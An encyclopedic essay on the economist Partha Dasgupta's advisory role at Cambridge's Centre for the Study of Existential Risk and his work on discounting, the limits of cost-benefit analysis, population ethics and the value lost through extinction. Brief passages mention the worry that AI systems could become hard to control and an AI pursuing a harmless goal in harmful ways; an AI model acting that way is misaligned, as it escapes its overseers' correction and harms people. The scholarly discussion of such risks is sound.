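# Partha Dasgupta and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

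## Dasgupta's posts and work at the centre

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) study dangers that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation. The philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the centre in November 2012. The economist Sir Partha Dasgupta advised it in its early years, guided one of its first research projects and chaired its Management Board.

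The founders wrote in CSER's *About us* that they wanted to steer a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation towards giving the human species a long-term future. An international advisory panel, which included Stephen Hawking, joined them. CSER was largely a group of eminent people with other jobs until its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, almost three years after the founding.

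### The risks the centre studies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, gave its definition of existential risk in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, an undated interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation, a funder. Such a risk is a threat that might kill off humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to flourish. The second half widens the definition to include, for example, a nuclear war that left survivors on a planet where they could never properly rebuild.

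A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm that may stop short of extinction. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, an account of CSER's influence submitted to the 2021 national assessment of British research, describes a catastrophe on the scale of the Black Death as a moral disaster for the people alive at the time. If it also threw civilisation off course, later generations would lose as well. CSER's researchers sometimes use the broader term "extreme risk" for both kinds, as Avin, Sundaram and colleagues did in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to the UK Parliament.

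Extreme technological risk is CSER's own term for a high-impact risk, often of low probability, that arises from technology. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, the centre's main early funder, explained the worry on its grant page, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. New technologies might give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm, and artificial intelligence might take that power out of human control altogether. Such risks are also hard to assess because scientists have given them little serious attention.

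In practice the centre used the word "technological" loosely. On its project page, CSER grouped together risks from "human technology and activity", listing climate change and ecological collapse alongside engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Dasgupta's subject, environmental economics, falls within the centre's remit only because of this loose usage.

### Why such a centre would want Dasgupta

Dasgupta, born in Dhaka in 1942, had been emeritus for two years when CSER began. He had held a chair at the London School of Economics and then, from 1985 to 2010, at Cambridge. From 1989 to 1992 he was professor of both economics and philosophy at Stanford University, where he also directed the programme on ethics in society, according to Academia Europaea's *Partha S. Dasgupta*. Few economists have held posts in both fields, and this would probably have interested CSER's founders, one of whom was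 a philosopher.

Dasgupta's research also suited the centre. He had written with Geoffrey Heal on exhaustible resources, and with Eric Maskin on uncertainty and discounting (giving a future gain or loss less weight than the same one today). His books since the 1980s had dealt with natural resources, destitution, and how human well-being depends on the natural environment. This work is relevant to how much people now should give up to protect people who do not yet exist, a question the centre's researchers also ask. CSER justified its flagship project partly on the grounds that future generations have no voice in present politics and that disregarding their interests seems discriminatory.

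That explanation of why the founders approached Dasgupta is inferred from his work. Their published account of the centre does not mention him.

There is better evidence that Dasgupta's respectability was another attraction. In a public exchange in 2019 about his work for the British government, a co-director of CSER wrote that existential risk had been "a flaky-seeming topic not so long ago", and argued that the centre's links with a leading scholar helped to persuade governments that people in the field do good work and deserve trust. Dasgupta had high standing as a Fellow of the Royal Society and a former president of the Royal Economic Society. But the co-director was defending a current appointment, not recalling why anyone had recruited Dasgupta.

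### The first large project

Dasgupta's role first shows up in a job advertisement. On 22 March 2015 CSER (2015) announced that it was hiring up to four postdoctoral researchers for a project on extreme technological risk. It described several subprojects as "shovel-ready" and gave the name of a senior figure beside each:

- the ethics and evaluation of extreme technological risk, with Dasgupta;
- horizon-scanning and foresight (the systematic search for early signs of new threats), with William Sutherland, a Cambridge conservation scientist;
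- responsible innovation, with Robert Doubleday and Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

The list was open-ended, and applicants could propose something else.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project, awarding $2,744,668 for the period from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, with Price as project director. The plan was to start from a rough model of what the study and management of extreme technological risk would require, put parts of the model into practice, and revise it based on what worked. The foundation expected both scientific papers and practical results, such as agreed good practice for reducing the risks.

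The project CSER advertised as "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk" is very probably the one Templeton funded as "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", although CSER did not mention Templeton in the advertisement. The subject is the same, the hiring ran a few months ahead of the grant, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later described both Dasgupta and Sutherland as advisers on "our main project", which he called by the Templeton title.

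The advertisement's only indication of how much guiding Dasgupta did is the word "with". Price held the grant, and the postdoctoral researchers were to bring and defend their own research plans, so Dasgupta was most likely a senior guide to work that other people carried out. What CSER has published since is consistent with this. Its page on the project links to roughly thirty papers, reports and recorded lectures. Sutherland co-authored several, including two horizon scans of conservation issues, and Dasgupta authored none. The list is loose and therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that the two guides worked in different ways. Who wrote up the ethics and evaluation subproject is a separate question from its substance, which was how to judge extreme risks when ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails.

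Ó hÉigeartaigh described a second role for Dasgupta in his interview. He went through the threats that worried him and mentioned which advisers the centre relied on for each. Rees was the one most concerned about engineered organisms and bioweapons. Price, Tallinn and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had raised the worry that AI systems might become very difficult to control. Templeton World Charity Foundation quotes him as saying that the centre had taken guidance from Dasgupta and Sutherland on the loss of species. He did not connect Dasgupta with AI. Dasgupta therefore advised on one particular risk as well as on a method meant to apply to every extreme risk.

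Templeton paid for a successor project, "A Science of Global Risk". By early 2020 CSER had recruited three people for it: one to study how to communicate global risks, one to work on public policy, and a part-time research assistant for Rees. None of them was recruited to work on the ethics and evaluation of risk.

### Talks

Dasgupta's only firmly dated talk for CSER was on 26 October 2016, when he shared an hour with Rees, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Bonnie Wintle, a research associate at the centre. The university's talks.cam entry, *Surviving the 21st Century* (2016), lists all four speakers as members of CSER. They spoke to conservationists in the David Attenborough Building, as part of the Cambridge Conservation Seminars rather than a series run by the centre. The organisers posted no abstract, so the entry does not show what Dasgupta argued.

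Any further record of Dasgupta's work at the centre is most likely to be in the programmes of its Cambridge Conferences on Catastrophic Risk, held in 2016 and 2018. The staff planned a third for April 2020 but postponed it when the pandemic came. Dasgupta spoke alongside Rees and Charles Kennel in a seminar series on climate and sustainability, but the Centre for Science and Policy ran that series.

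Dasgupta does not seem to have been a regular speaker at the centre's own events, at least by the end of the 2010s. CSER published the speakers for its public lectures and weekly work-in-progress seminars from September 2019 to January 2020, and he gave none of the about twenty talks listed. Five months is a small sample, and he was busy with a review for the Treasury at the time, though he was also chairing the centre's board in this period or very close to it.

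### Chair of the Management Board

The clearest statement of Dasgupta's post is in CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019), from that spring, which describes him as Chair of the centre's Management Board. CSER's staff wrote these reports for the Board about twice a year and published a public version. The University of Cambridge later shortened his title to "Chair of CSER" in its submission to the research assessment. An outsider could take this to mean that he ran the centre, but it had its own directors for that. The staff table in the same submission lists him as an emeritus professor of economics, with no separate post at the centre.

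It is unclear when Dasgupta became chair, since neither CSER nor the university gave a date. According to the submission, he "is now leading" the Treasury's review of the economics of biodiversity, which was published in 2021. The submission also describes events of late 2019, so the university still regarded him as chair at some point between the end of 2019 and early 2021. The documents support a term of about two years, but he may have served much longer.

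The Board's role is nearly as obscure. Its members received news of the staff's meetings with policymakers, hiring, workshops, visitors and publications, as a body with general oversight would. CSER did not say in the public versions of its reports whether members also set budgets, approved appointments or chose research topics. This matters for any claim about influence, because a chair is in a much stronger position to shape research if the board steers it than if the board only hears reports twice a year.

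Both CSER and the university also counted Dasgupta's outside work among the centre's achievements. In its 2019 report, CSER listed his appointment to lead the Treasury review as one of its highlights. It also announced three forthcoming books, two of them by Dasgupta. One of his, *Time and the Generations*, grew out of lectures he had given at Columbia University. The university presented his part in a 2014 Vatican workshop as a notable case of the centre's engagement with policy. He had belonged to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences since 1997, fifteen years before CSER existed, and the workshop took place more than a year before the centre's first postdoctoral researcher arrived. The national assessment rewards universities for showing that their research has had effects outside academia, so the university had a reason to define the centre's work broadly. This doesn't make the claims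 false, but a book or report by Dasgupta is not automatically a product of CSER, and the people who listed these had an interest in treating them as such.

### The co-founder label

Two organisations go further and call him "a co-founder" of CSER. One is the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), in its profile *Professor Sir Partha Dasgupta*. The other is the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with existential risk, in a biography of the same title. Lifeboat could have taken the phrase from another source. CSaP's description is harder to dismiss, because CSaP is part of the same university as CSER and was a partner in the centre's first large project.

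Even so, the label is probably wrong. CSER's own history names three founders and says the advisers joined afterwards. The university names the same three in the submission in which it calls Dasgupta the chair, so it knew of his role and did not consider him a founder. CSER's January 2025 list of its people marked Rees and Tallinn as co-founders. *Professor Sir Partha Dasgupta*, a biography by Trinity Hall, the Cambridge college where he was once a Fellow, covers his part in setting up a network of environmental economists in South Asia and an academic journal but does not mention CSER. He would presumably have wanted the centre included if he had founded it.

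It is unclear where the label came from. Dasgupta was attached to the centre before it had any postdoctoral researchers, and people at the university may not have distinguished an early senior adviser from a founder.

### The centre and Dasgupta in 2026

Since 2023, CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER's director in 2026 is Sonja Amadae, according to the institute's *Sonja Amadae*. She followed Matthew Connelly, who was director in January 2025.

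By that January the centre had an Advisory Board, which did not include Dasgupta. Its members included Rees, Tallinn, and the guides of the other two subprojects from 2015, Sutherland and Doubleday. If the Advisory Board replaced the old Management Board, which seems likely, his chairmanship had ended by the start of 2025. He may still have a looser tie to the centre, since it also has Distinguished Fellows. Trinity Hall's biography, which runs up to an award he received in December 2025, lists no current post at CSER.

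## Weighing extreme risks when cost-benefit analysis breaks down

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety measure is worth its price. They add up the expected gains and losses in a common unit, usually money. The subproject Dasgupta guided was about whether this method fails for extreme technological risks and what could replace it.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) described the work twice in 2015 while trying to hire a researcher for it. The first description was in *Postdoctoral researcher*, an April advertisement to philosophers. The successful applicant would look for the limits of standard cost-benefit analysis, develop a version better suited to extreme technological risk, and then work out how much reducing such risks matters compared with other global priorities.

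CSER advertised the post again in October, presumably because it had not filled it in the spring. In CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, the limits of cost-benefit analysis and the comparison with other priorities were still on the list, along with some new topics:

- population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist;
- how to evaluate small probabilities of large payoffs;
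- how to judge humanity's long-term future when unsure which moral view is right.

The October list no longer included the plan to build a better version of cost-benefit analysis. CSER offered the list only as examples, so the omission may mean little, but the list reads more like a philosopher's set of hard problems than a plan for a tool.

The October advertisement is also clearer about Dasgupta's role. The researcher would report to Price but work "under the direction and guidance" of Dasgupta, whereas the wording in the April advertisement was only "working with". This is the best evidence that CSER expected him to direct the research and not just lend his name to it.

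### Discounting

A safety measure costs money now, but the catastrophe it prevents might be centuries away. Economists compare the two by discounting, and many set the discount rate with the Ramsey rule, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate: the yearly rate at which an extra pound of consumption loses weight the later it comes.
- δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which well-being itself loses weight because it comes later.
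- g is the yearly growth rate of average consumption.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, the value of a further pound to them falls by about η%.

There are two reasons to discount. People may care less about later well-being (δ), and later people may be richer and need the money less (ηg).

Small differences in the discount rate r have large effects over long periods. A loss of £1 trillion in 200 years counts as about £2.7 billion today at a rate of 3%, and about £137 billion at 1%. A government that could certainly prevent the loss by spending £50 billion now should do so at 1% but not at 3%.

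In *Discounting climate change* (2008), Dasgupta used the rule to explain a dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern, who wanted strong, immediate action on climate change, and William Nordhaus, who wanted to start slowly. Both set η at 1, but Stern set δ at 0.1% a year and Nordhaus at 3%. If consumption grows at 1.3% a year, Stern's discount rate is 1.4% and Nordhaus's is 4.3%, so climate damage a century away counts 17 times as much for Stern as for Nordhaus. Dasgupta concluded that the disagreement came mostly from δ, which is an ethical choice, and not from climate science.

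Dasgupta wanted δ close to zero. A δ of 2% gives people 35 years from now half the weight of people today, and he found the philosophers' case against this "hard to rebut". But he thought both economists had set η too low. He tested their value of 1 in a simple model where capital earns 4% a year. With δ at 0.1%, the present generation ought to save 97% of its output for descendants who will be far richer anyway. With η at 3, the figure falls to a more believable 32%.

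A high η has awkward results too. If η is 3, taking 1% from someone who lives on $360 a year is as bad as taking 93% from someone who lives on $36,000. Dasgupta still suggested values between 2 and 4.

### Extinction as a reason to discount

Even someone who thinks all generations matter equally has a reason to set δ slightly above zero, because humanity might die out. Dasgupta took this argument from the economist Menahem Yaari. If humanity has the same small chance of extinction every year, an analyst can forecast the future as if extinction were impossible and discount future well-being at a rate equal to that chance. Well-being in the distant future counts for less because there may be nobody to enjoy it.

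Stern justified his 0.1% this way. It implies a chance of extinction of almost 10% per century, so it is not a negligible risk.

This shortcut assumes that no policy can change the risk of extinction, which is a serious limitation for CSER because it wanted to evaluate policies that do. If a policy halves the yearly risk, it also lowers δ, so the analyst can't fix the discount rate before assessing the policy. They have to compare a longer human future with a shorter one, which requires a view on the value of lives that might never be lived.

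The Ramsey rule also only prices small changes in consumption. Dasgupta derived it for small changes, and the end of civilisation is not one.

### When the sum has no answer

If consumption shrinks, g is negative and the discount rate can fall below zero. Later losses then count for more than present ones, because they hit poorer people. Some of Dasgupta's American friends found examples like this unrealistic, but he pointed out that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa had negative growth between 1970 and 2000.

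For example, suppose that η = 3, δ = 0.1%, and consumption shrinks by 1% a year for ever. The discount rate is then 0.1% − 3%, or −2.9%. A loss of £1 in 100 years counts as about £19 today, and a loss of £1 in 200 years as about £360. If people lose £1 every year, each year adds more to the total than the year before, and the total grows without limit.

Even if this scenario has only a one-in-a-million chance, a millionth of an unlimited loss is still unlimited, so the scenario outweighs everything else in the analysis. Any policy that makes it slightly less bad appears to be worth any price. The total is finite only if δ is above 3%, and if δ stands for extinction risk, that means humanity has about a 95% chance of dying out within a century.

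Dasgupta reached a similar result by a different argument. He imagined an economy whose wealth earns a random return each year. Society chooses how much to save to maximise expected well-being over an infinite future. When η is above 1, uncertainty is a reason to save more as a precaution. With η at 3, the best saving rate rises from 32% of output without risk to 38% with modest risk and 48% with roughly double that risk.

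Past a certain level of risk, the formula requires society to save all of its wealth or more, which is absurd because nobody would ever consume anything. Every saving rate short of 100% scores worse than some higher rate, but saving everything is the worst policy. Dasgupta concluded that no optimal policy exists and that cost-benefit analysis becomes "meaningless". With an average return of 4%, this happens once the standard deviation of returns reaches about 17 percentage points, an uncertainty he called large "but perhaps not remarkably so".

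Cost-benefit analysis breaks down in the model because well-being has no lower limit. As consumption approaches zero, well-being falls towards minus infinity, so even a remote chance of a long run of terrible years dominates the calculation. Other economists, notably Martin Weitzman, had worried about "thick-tailed" risks, where extreme outcomes are more likely than a normal bell curve would suggest. Dasgupta's result is more troubling in one way, because it arises even with thin tails.

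It does not follow that cost-benefit analysis always fails when a risk is extreme. The result depends on an infinite time horizon, a high enough η that stays the same however poor people become, and a lot of uncertainty. Dasgupta considered dropping some of these assumptions but was not satisfied with any of the options:

- An analyst could cap how bad returns can get, but there is no principled place to put the cap.
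- They could cap how bad life can get, but economists had little experience with models of this kind.
- They could stop counting at some future date, but any date would be arbitrary.
- They could assume that extinction becomes ever more likely over time, but nobody knows how to model this in a scientifically reasonable way.

He also rejected setting η close to 1, which would remove the problem but is bad ethics for the reasons above. A cap on how bad life can get seems the most natural option, since few people would pay an unlimited amount to remove a tiny chance of ruin.

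Stern had proposed that rich countries spend 2% of their GDP on climate change. Dasgupta concluded that a person could reasonably believe humanity should spend much more than this, even if they couldn't justify it with a formal model. He added that the same limits apply to the economics of biodiversity loss.

He published the paper four years before CSER existed, and CSER did not cite it in either advertisement. But the limits of cost-benefit analysis and the problem of small probabilities are central to it, so it is a good guide to what he could have brought to the subproject.

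### What the subproject produced

The researcher was almost certainly SJ Beard, a moral philosopher who then published as Simon Beard. No document explicitly connects Beard to the advertisement, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. Beard worked at the University of Cambridge from April 2016, a few months after the advertised start date. HuffPost's author page for Simon Beard gives Beard's subject as "the Evaluation of Extreme Technological Risks", nearly word for word the name of the subproject. According to CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre that housed CSER, the Templeton grant paid for Beard's work, which included finding alternatives to cost-benefit analysis that could account for future generations.

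Beard came from a post in population ethics at Oxford. Before working with Dasgupta, Beard had therefore already specialised in one of the topics that CSER added in October. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, they called *Reasons and Persons*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit, their favourite book.

Cost-benefit analysis needs both the likelihood of a catastrophe and its severity. The most substantial result was about how researchers estimate the likelihood, which Beard, Rowe and Fox examined in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2024, first published in 2020). They collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for small research groups, and usefulness to policymakers.

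Some researchers extrapolate from the past, which is reasonable for asteroid impacts because they have a historical record. For something new, such as a pandemic that starts with a modified virus in a laboratory, researchers may multiply the probabilities of each step in a chain of events. Others use no evidence about specific hazards. In the "doomsday argument", for example, philosophers reason from the assumption that people alive today are unlikely to be among the very first humans. Estimates from different versions of this argument range from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it does so within a century. Beard and colleagues graded the doomsday argument as easy to use but very poor on every other criterion.

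They found no single best method, but wanted researchers to make more use of structured ways of questioning experts. They also found that people in their own field often repeated badly made estimates when better ones existed. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply that builds on the paper, calls it "excellent".

Beard also worked on discounting. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that moral concern for future well-being should decline over time, partly because people have special duties to those closer to them. This is a moral case for a positive δ in the Ramsey rule, separate from the risk of extinction. Dasgupta had leaned the other way in a 2008 paper. He considered the economist Kenneth Arrow's proposal that each generation should give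 its own well-being extra weight, but rejected it for public decisions.

In May 2017 Beard and the philosopher Kai Spiekermann also held a workshop at CSER on how to act when a catastrophe is possible but nobody can reliably estimate its probability. This is close to Dasgupta's problem, though the summary of the University of Nottingham's *Risk, Uncertainty and Catastrophe Scenarios* cites Weitzman and several philosophers but not Dasgupta. On 6 and 7 June 2019 Beard led another workshop, "Evaluating Extreme Technological Risks", which, according to CSER, brought philosophers and economists together to discuss problems of method.

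A week later, Oxford researchers took up the same questions at the Global Priorities Institute's *Workshop on the Economics of Catastrophe*. One speaker discussed how a Ramsey model could include efforts to reduce extinction risk, which Yaari's shortcut leaves out. Another, Aurélie Méjean, presented a climate model in which even a very small risk of catastrophe justified strict climate policies under a range of ethical views.

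The subproject produced useful work on probabilities and on the ethics of the future. But judging by their titles, none of the outputs on CSER's project page provides the better version of cost-benefit analysis that CSER wanted in April 2015.

### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Extreme risks may not require a new version of cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

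They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated the risks over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war (his first two figures are for existential catastrophes, a stricter category). Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the US government, including better detection of new pathogens and research on AI safety, and evaluate it as follows:

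1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and reduces the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. This saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, which is well above the cost.

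About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest estimate is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar but do not derive it from evidence about the individual measures. On their cautious assumptions, a reduction of 0.06 points would only just cover the cost. Even if the package as a whole is worth its cost, some of the measures in it may not be. Their case is strongest for pandemics, where they can use history. They estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year. Their pandemic measures cost less than that.

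This argument is compatible with Dasgupta's. Shulman and Thornley get a definite answer because they count only ten years and put a fixed price on each death. In effect, they adopt two of the ways around the problem that he found unsatisfactory, a cut-off date and a cap on the loss. These limits are arbitrary for deciding how much humanity should ever be willing to spend to survive, but they matter much less for deciding whether governments should spend more than they do today, because the case for spending more holds even with most of the future left out.

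Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason to prefer the standard method. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future lives would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. Dasgupta similarly warned ethicists in 2008 against issuing instructions "like a philosopher-king". So even if Beard had found a better version of cost-benefit analysis, a democratic government might have had good reasons not to use it.

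### Artificial intelligence

AI was within the subproject's scope from the start. In October 2015 CSER named it, along with nuclear power, bioengineering and geoengineering, as a technology whose benefits and risks policymakers have to weigh. But the post was for work on a general method, and CSER's April advertisement had put the analysis of particular risks, including AI, in a separate strand of research.

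AI is a hard case for any such method because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from. Beard and colleagues mention that the researcher Roman Yampolskiy used past AI failures to predict future ones, but he did not put a probability on them. Ord's 10% is a personal judgement, and it assumes only a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, a timeline that now looks far too slow. His estimate is also the largest of the three risks in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. By October 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, had published a report on what would have to be true for measures against AI risks to be worth their cost.

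People other than Dasgupta led CSER's main work on AI. Its best-known output is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how criminals and hostile states might use AI. Cambridge credits the report to Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, and says it influenced OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to delay publishing some of its results. In the same submission, Cambridge credits Dasgupta with the Vatican workshop on sustainability.

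In 2019, Avin co-led a workshop on trust in AI development and ran more than thirty exercises on possible AI futures. Price and Yang Liu led a workshop on decision theory and AI, and ran another with Ó hÉigeartaigh on cooperation between China and the West.

The Templeton project had a different adviser for AI, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited him in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation when explaining how an AI system might pursue a harmless goal in harmful ways. The centre's interest in AI came from its founders. The Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* traces it to a 2011 meeting, when Price was startled that someone as successful in computing as Tallinn took the danger seriously.

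## What is lost if humanity ends

Total utilitarianism gives the simplest answer to how much unlived lives should count. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it, so the loss from extinction includes the well-being of everyone who would otherwise have lived.

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because humanity's whole future depends on the surviving 1%.

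Dasgupta discusses what would be lost if humanity ended in "Existential Risks and Informed Ends", a chapter of *Time and the Generations* (2019), and again in *On Natural Capital* (US edition 2026). He agrees that unlived lives count, but gives them less weight than the lives of people who already exist. He also thinks the living would lose something besides their lives if humanity went extinct.

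### Why he rejects total utilitarianism

The usual objection to total utilitarianism is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If only total wellbeing matters, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. In a version The Economist describes, each generation could delay human extinction by one generation if it lived a little less well. Maximising total wellbeing might justify further and further cuts, until human history was very long and very poor.

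Dasgupta does not make this objection. Maskin explains in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death* that Dasgupta thinks once we have decided where a life stops being good, we should accept that any life above that line is good. In *Birth and Death*, a 2016 paper that became the book's main essay, Dasgupta argues that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick misunderstood the line, which may be why others found the theory repugnant.

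Dasgupta's main objection comes from a case he calls "Replacement", which Beard and Kaczmarek retell. Someone will soon die unless we help. We can save them, and they will have 50 more happy years, or we can let them die and create a new person who will have 50 equally happy years. Both choices add the same amount of happiness, but many people think we have a stronger reason to save the existing person, because nobody misses out if we don't create the new one.

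Dasgupta derives generation-relative utilitarianism from this, which allows a generation to give less weight to the well-being of people it could create than to that of people who already exist. He adapted the idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that people may favour their own interests to some extent. Maskin points out that Scheffler's principle could also allow each person to put less weight on everyone else, including others alive today, whereas Dasgupta counts all existing people equally. Maskin doesn't recommend this alternative, but it shows that "Replacement" alone doesn't justify drawing the line around a generation. The case also doesn't establish how much less a possible person should count.

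### A worked example

The following is a simplified illustration, not Dasgupta's full model, which covers an indefinite series of generations.

Twenty people already exist and must decide how many more to create. Everyone will share 100 units of resources equally, so with N people in total each consumes c = 100/N. Each person's well-being is 1 − 1/c. At c = 1 life is neither good nor bad, and well-being approaches 1 as consumption rises. This formula has an η of 2, the bottom of the range Dasgupta favoured for the Ramsey rule.

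A total utilitarian multiplies well-being per person by the number of people, N. A generation-relative utilitarian who gives possible people half weight instead multiplies well-being per person by 20 + ½(N − 20).

| People | Consumption each | Well-being each | Total | Total with half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.8 | 16 | 16 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 24 | **18** |
| 50 | 2 | 0.5 | **25** | 17.5 |

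Under total utilitarianism, the best population is 50 people with c = 2. If newcomers' well-being counts for half, the best population is 40 people with c = 2.5. Going from 20 people to 40 lowers the original 20 people's combined well-being by 4 units. The newcomers gain 12 units, which count as 6, so creating them is worthwhile, but creating another ten is not.

If possible people count for a quarter or less, the original 20 should create nobody, because even the first newcomer would lower their well-being by more than the newcomer's life adds to the sum. Giving possible people partial weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a generation should have any successors.

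Cafaro's *What is the optimal human population?* reports that Dasgupta got an ideal population of between 0.5 and 5 billion when he applied his theory to rough global figures. He thinks people are using up the natural resources that later generations will need, so a smaller population could last longer. The low figure therefore isn't a sign that he cares less about extinction.

### How bad extinction is if possible people count for less

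Suppose 8 billion people are alive and another 100 generations of the same size would follow, all with equally good lives. Under total utilitarianism, extinction would be the loss of 808 billion lives. If possible people count half as much as living people, the loss is equivalent to 408 billion lives. This is still 51 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, so Parfit's point about the last 1% still holds.

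But the weight might shrink with each generation. If the next generation counts half as much as the present one, the one after a quarter as much, and so on, all 100 later generations together count for about as much as the present one. Extinction is then only about twice as bad as the deaths alone. The formula for two groups of people doesn't settle which approach is right, and the choice between them matters far more than whether the weight is a half or a third.

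Some philosophers give possible people no weight. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "neutral about making happy people". The Economist objects that it may not matter if one couple decides against children, but it would be a catastrophe if every couple did. Roberts (2025) argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse. For Roberts, what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or will exist.

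Dasgupta takes a view between this position and total utilitarianism. So does Chappell (2024), who in *QB* finds it most plausible that the answer to how much we should care about future people lies in between.

### Rankings that go in a circle

If a person's weight depends on whether they already exist, comparisons between outcomes can contradict each other. *Repugnance and replacement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a useful example. One million people exist, and there are three possible futures:

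- **A:** they are the only people, with a well-being of 100 each.
- **A+:** they have 101 each, and 99 million extra people have 1 each.
- **Z:** all 100 million people have 3 each.

Suppose possible people have one-tenth weight. A+ scores 110.9 million, A scores 100 million and Z scores 32.7 million, so A+ is better than A and A is better than Z. But if the choice is only between A+ and Z, the same 100 million people will exist either way, so they should all count fully. Z is then better than A+, by 300 million to 200 million, which makes the ranking circular.

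Dasgupta replied to this charge in a lecture, which the Oxford Martin School's *'Birth and Death' with Sir Partha Dasgupta* (2016) dates to 15 January 2016. In the abstract (University of Oxford, *Birth and Death*), he calls the contradiction "illusory" because the population doing the judging has changed. The original million rank A+ first, then A, then Z, which isn't circular. Once the other 99 million exist, there is a new group of judges, who prefer Z to A+. The rankings conflict only if someone tries to judge all three futures from no standpoint. He had held a similar view for decades. In *Lives and well-being* (1988), he argued that we shouldn't expect a single ethical ranking when the size of future generations is a choice.

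This reply answers the logical objection, but a practical problem remains. The original million would choose A+, and then everyone together would want to move to Z, the future the original million liked least. *Repugnance and replacement* describes an earlier version of Dasgupta's view, from 1994, that avoids this problem in two steps. The first step rules out any future that is worse than another with the same number of people, which removes A+. The second selects whichever remaining future is best for the people who will exist in any case, which is A. But if Z contained even one extra person, the first step would no longer remove A+.

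Dasgupta's reply also limits what he can say about extinction. His theory lets a living generation call it a terrible loss from their own point of view, but provides no outside point of view from which to judge that the world would be worse.

### What the living would lose

Dasgupta finds something "cold and impersonal" in measuring extinction only by the well-being of people who would never exist, as he writes in an extract from *On Natural Capital* published by Literary Hub. He wanted a reason closer to home and found one in *The Fate of the Earth*, the writer Jonathan Schell's book about nuclear war. The argument goes roughly like this:

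1. Part of the value of our lives comes from things we hope will outlast us, such as works of art, discoveries, values and family customs.
2. These things last only if later people use them, enjoy them or pass them on.
3. Future people therefore add value to our lives now.
4. If nobody follows us, our lives lose that value.
5. Extinction is therefore a loss to the living, on top of their own deaths and the lives that never happen.

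Schell wrote mainly about artists and scientists. Dasgupta saw a problem with this, because everyone benefits from a future audience whether or not they help to produce one. If people cared only about the cost of raising children, they would all leave the job to others, and the artist would have no audience. He therefore extended the argument to private things, such as family stories and rituals, which parents can't rely on other families to keep alive.

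Dasgupta disagrees with Kant and the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who thought it unfair that later generations benefit from the work of earlier ones. He thinks earlier generations benefit too, because their descendants make their work last longer. He sees each generation as a trustee that inherits culture, nature and other assets and passes them on.

One worry is that this argument makes the end of humanity too much about us. A child's death is bad mainly because of what the child loses, not because the parents' customs die out. Dasgupta can reply that he still counts the well-being of possible people, and that the loss Schell describes is in addition to theirs. But Schell's argument can't support much of the case for a very long future. If humanity survives for another 10,000 years, most of our projects will have reached as many people as we could hope, and extinction after that would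 take little from us.

It is also unclear whether people lose anything if extinction comes without warning. Dasgupta describes the loss we would suffer if we discovered that nobody would come after us. A sudden extinction would prevent this loss if the discovery causes it, but not if our work loses value simply because it doesn't last.

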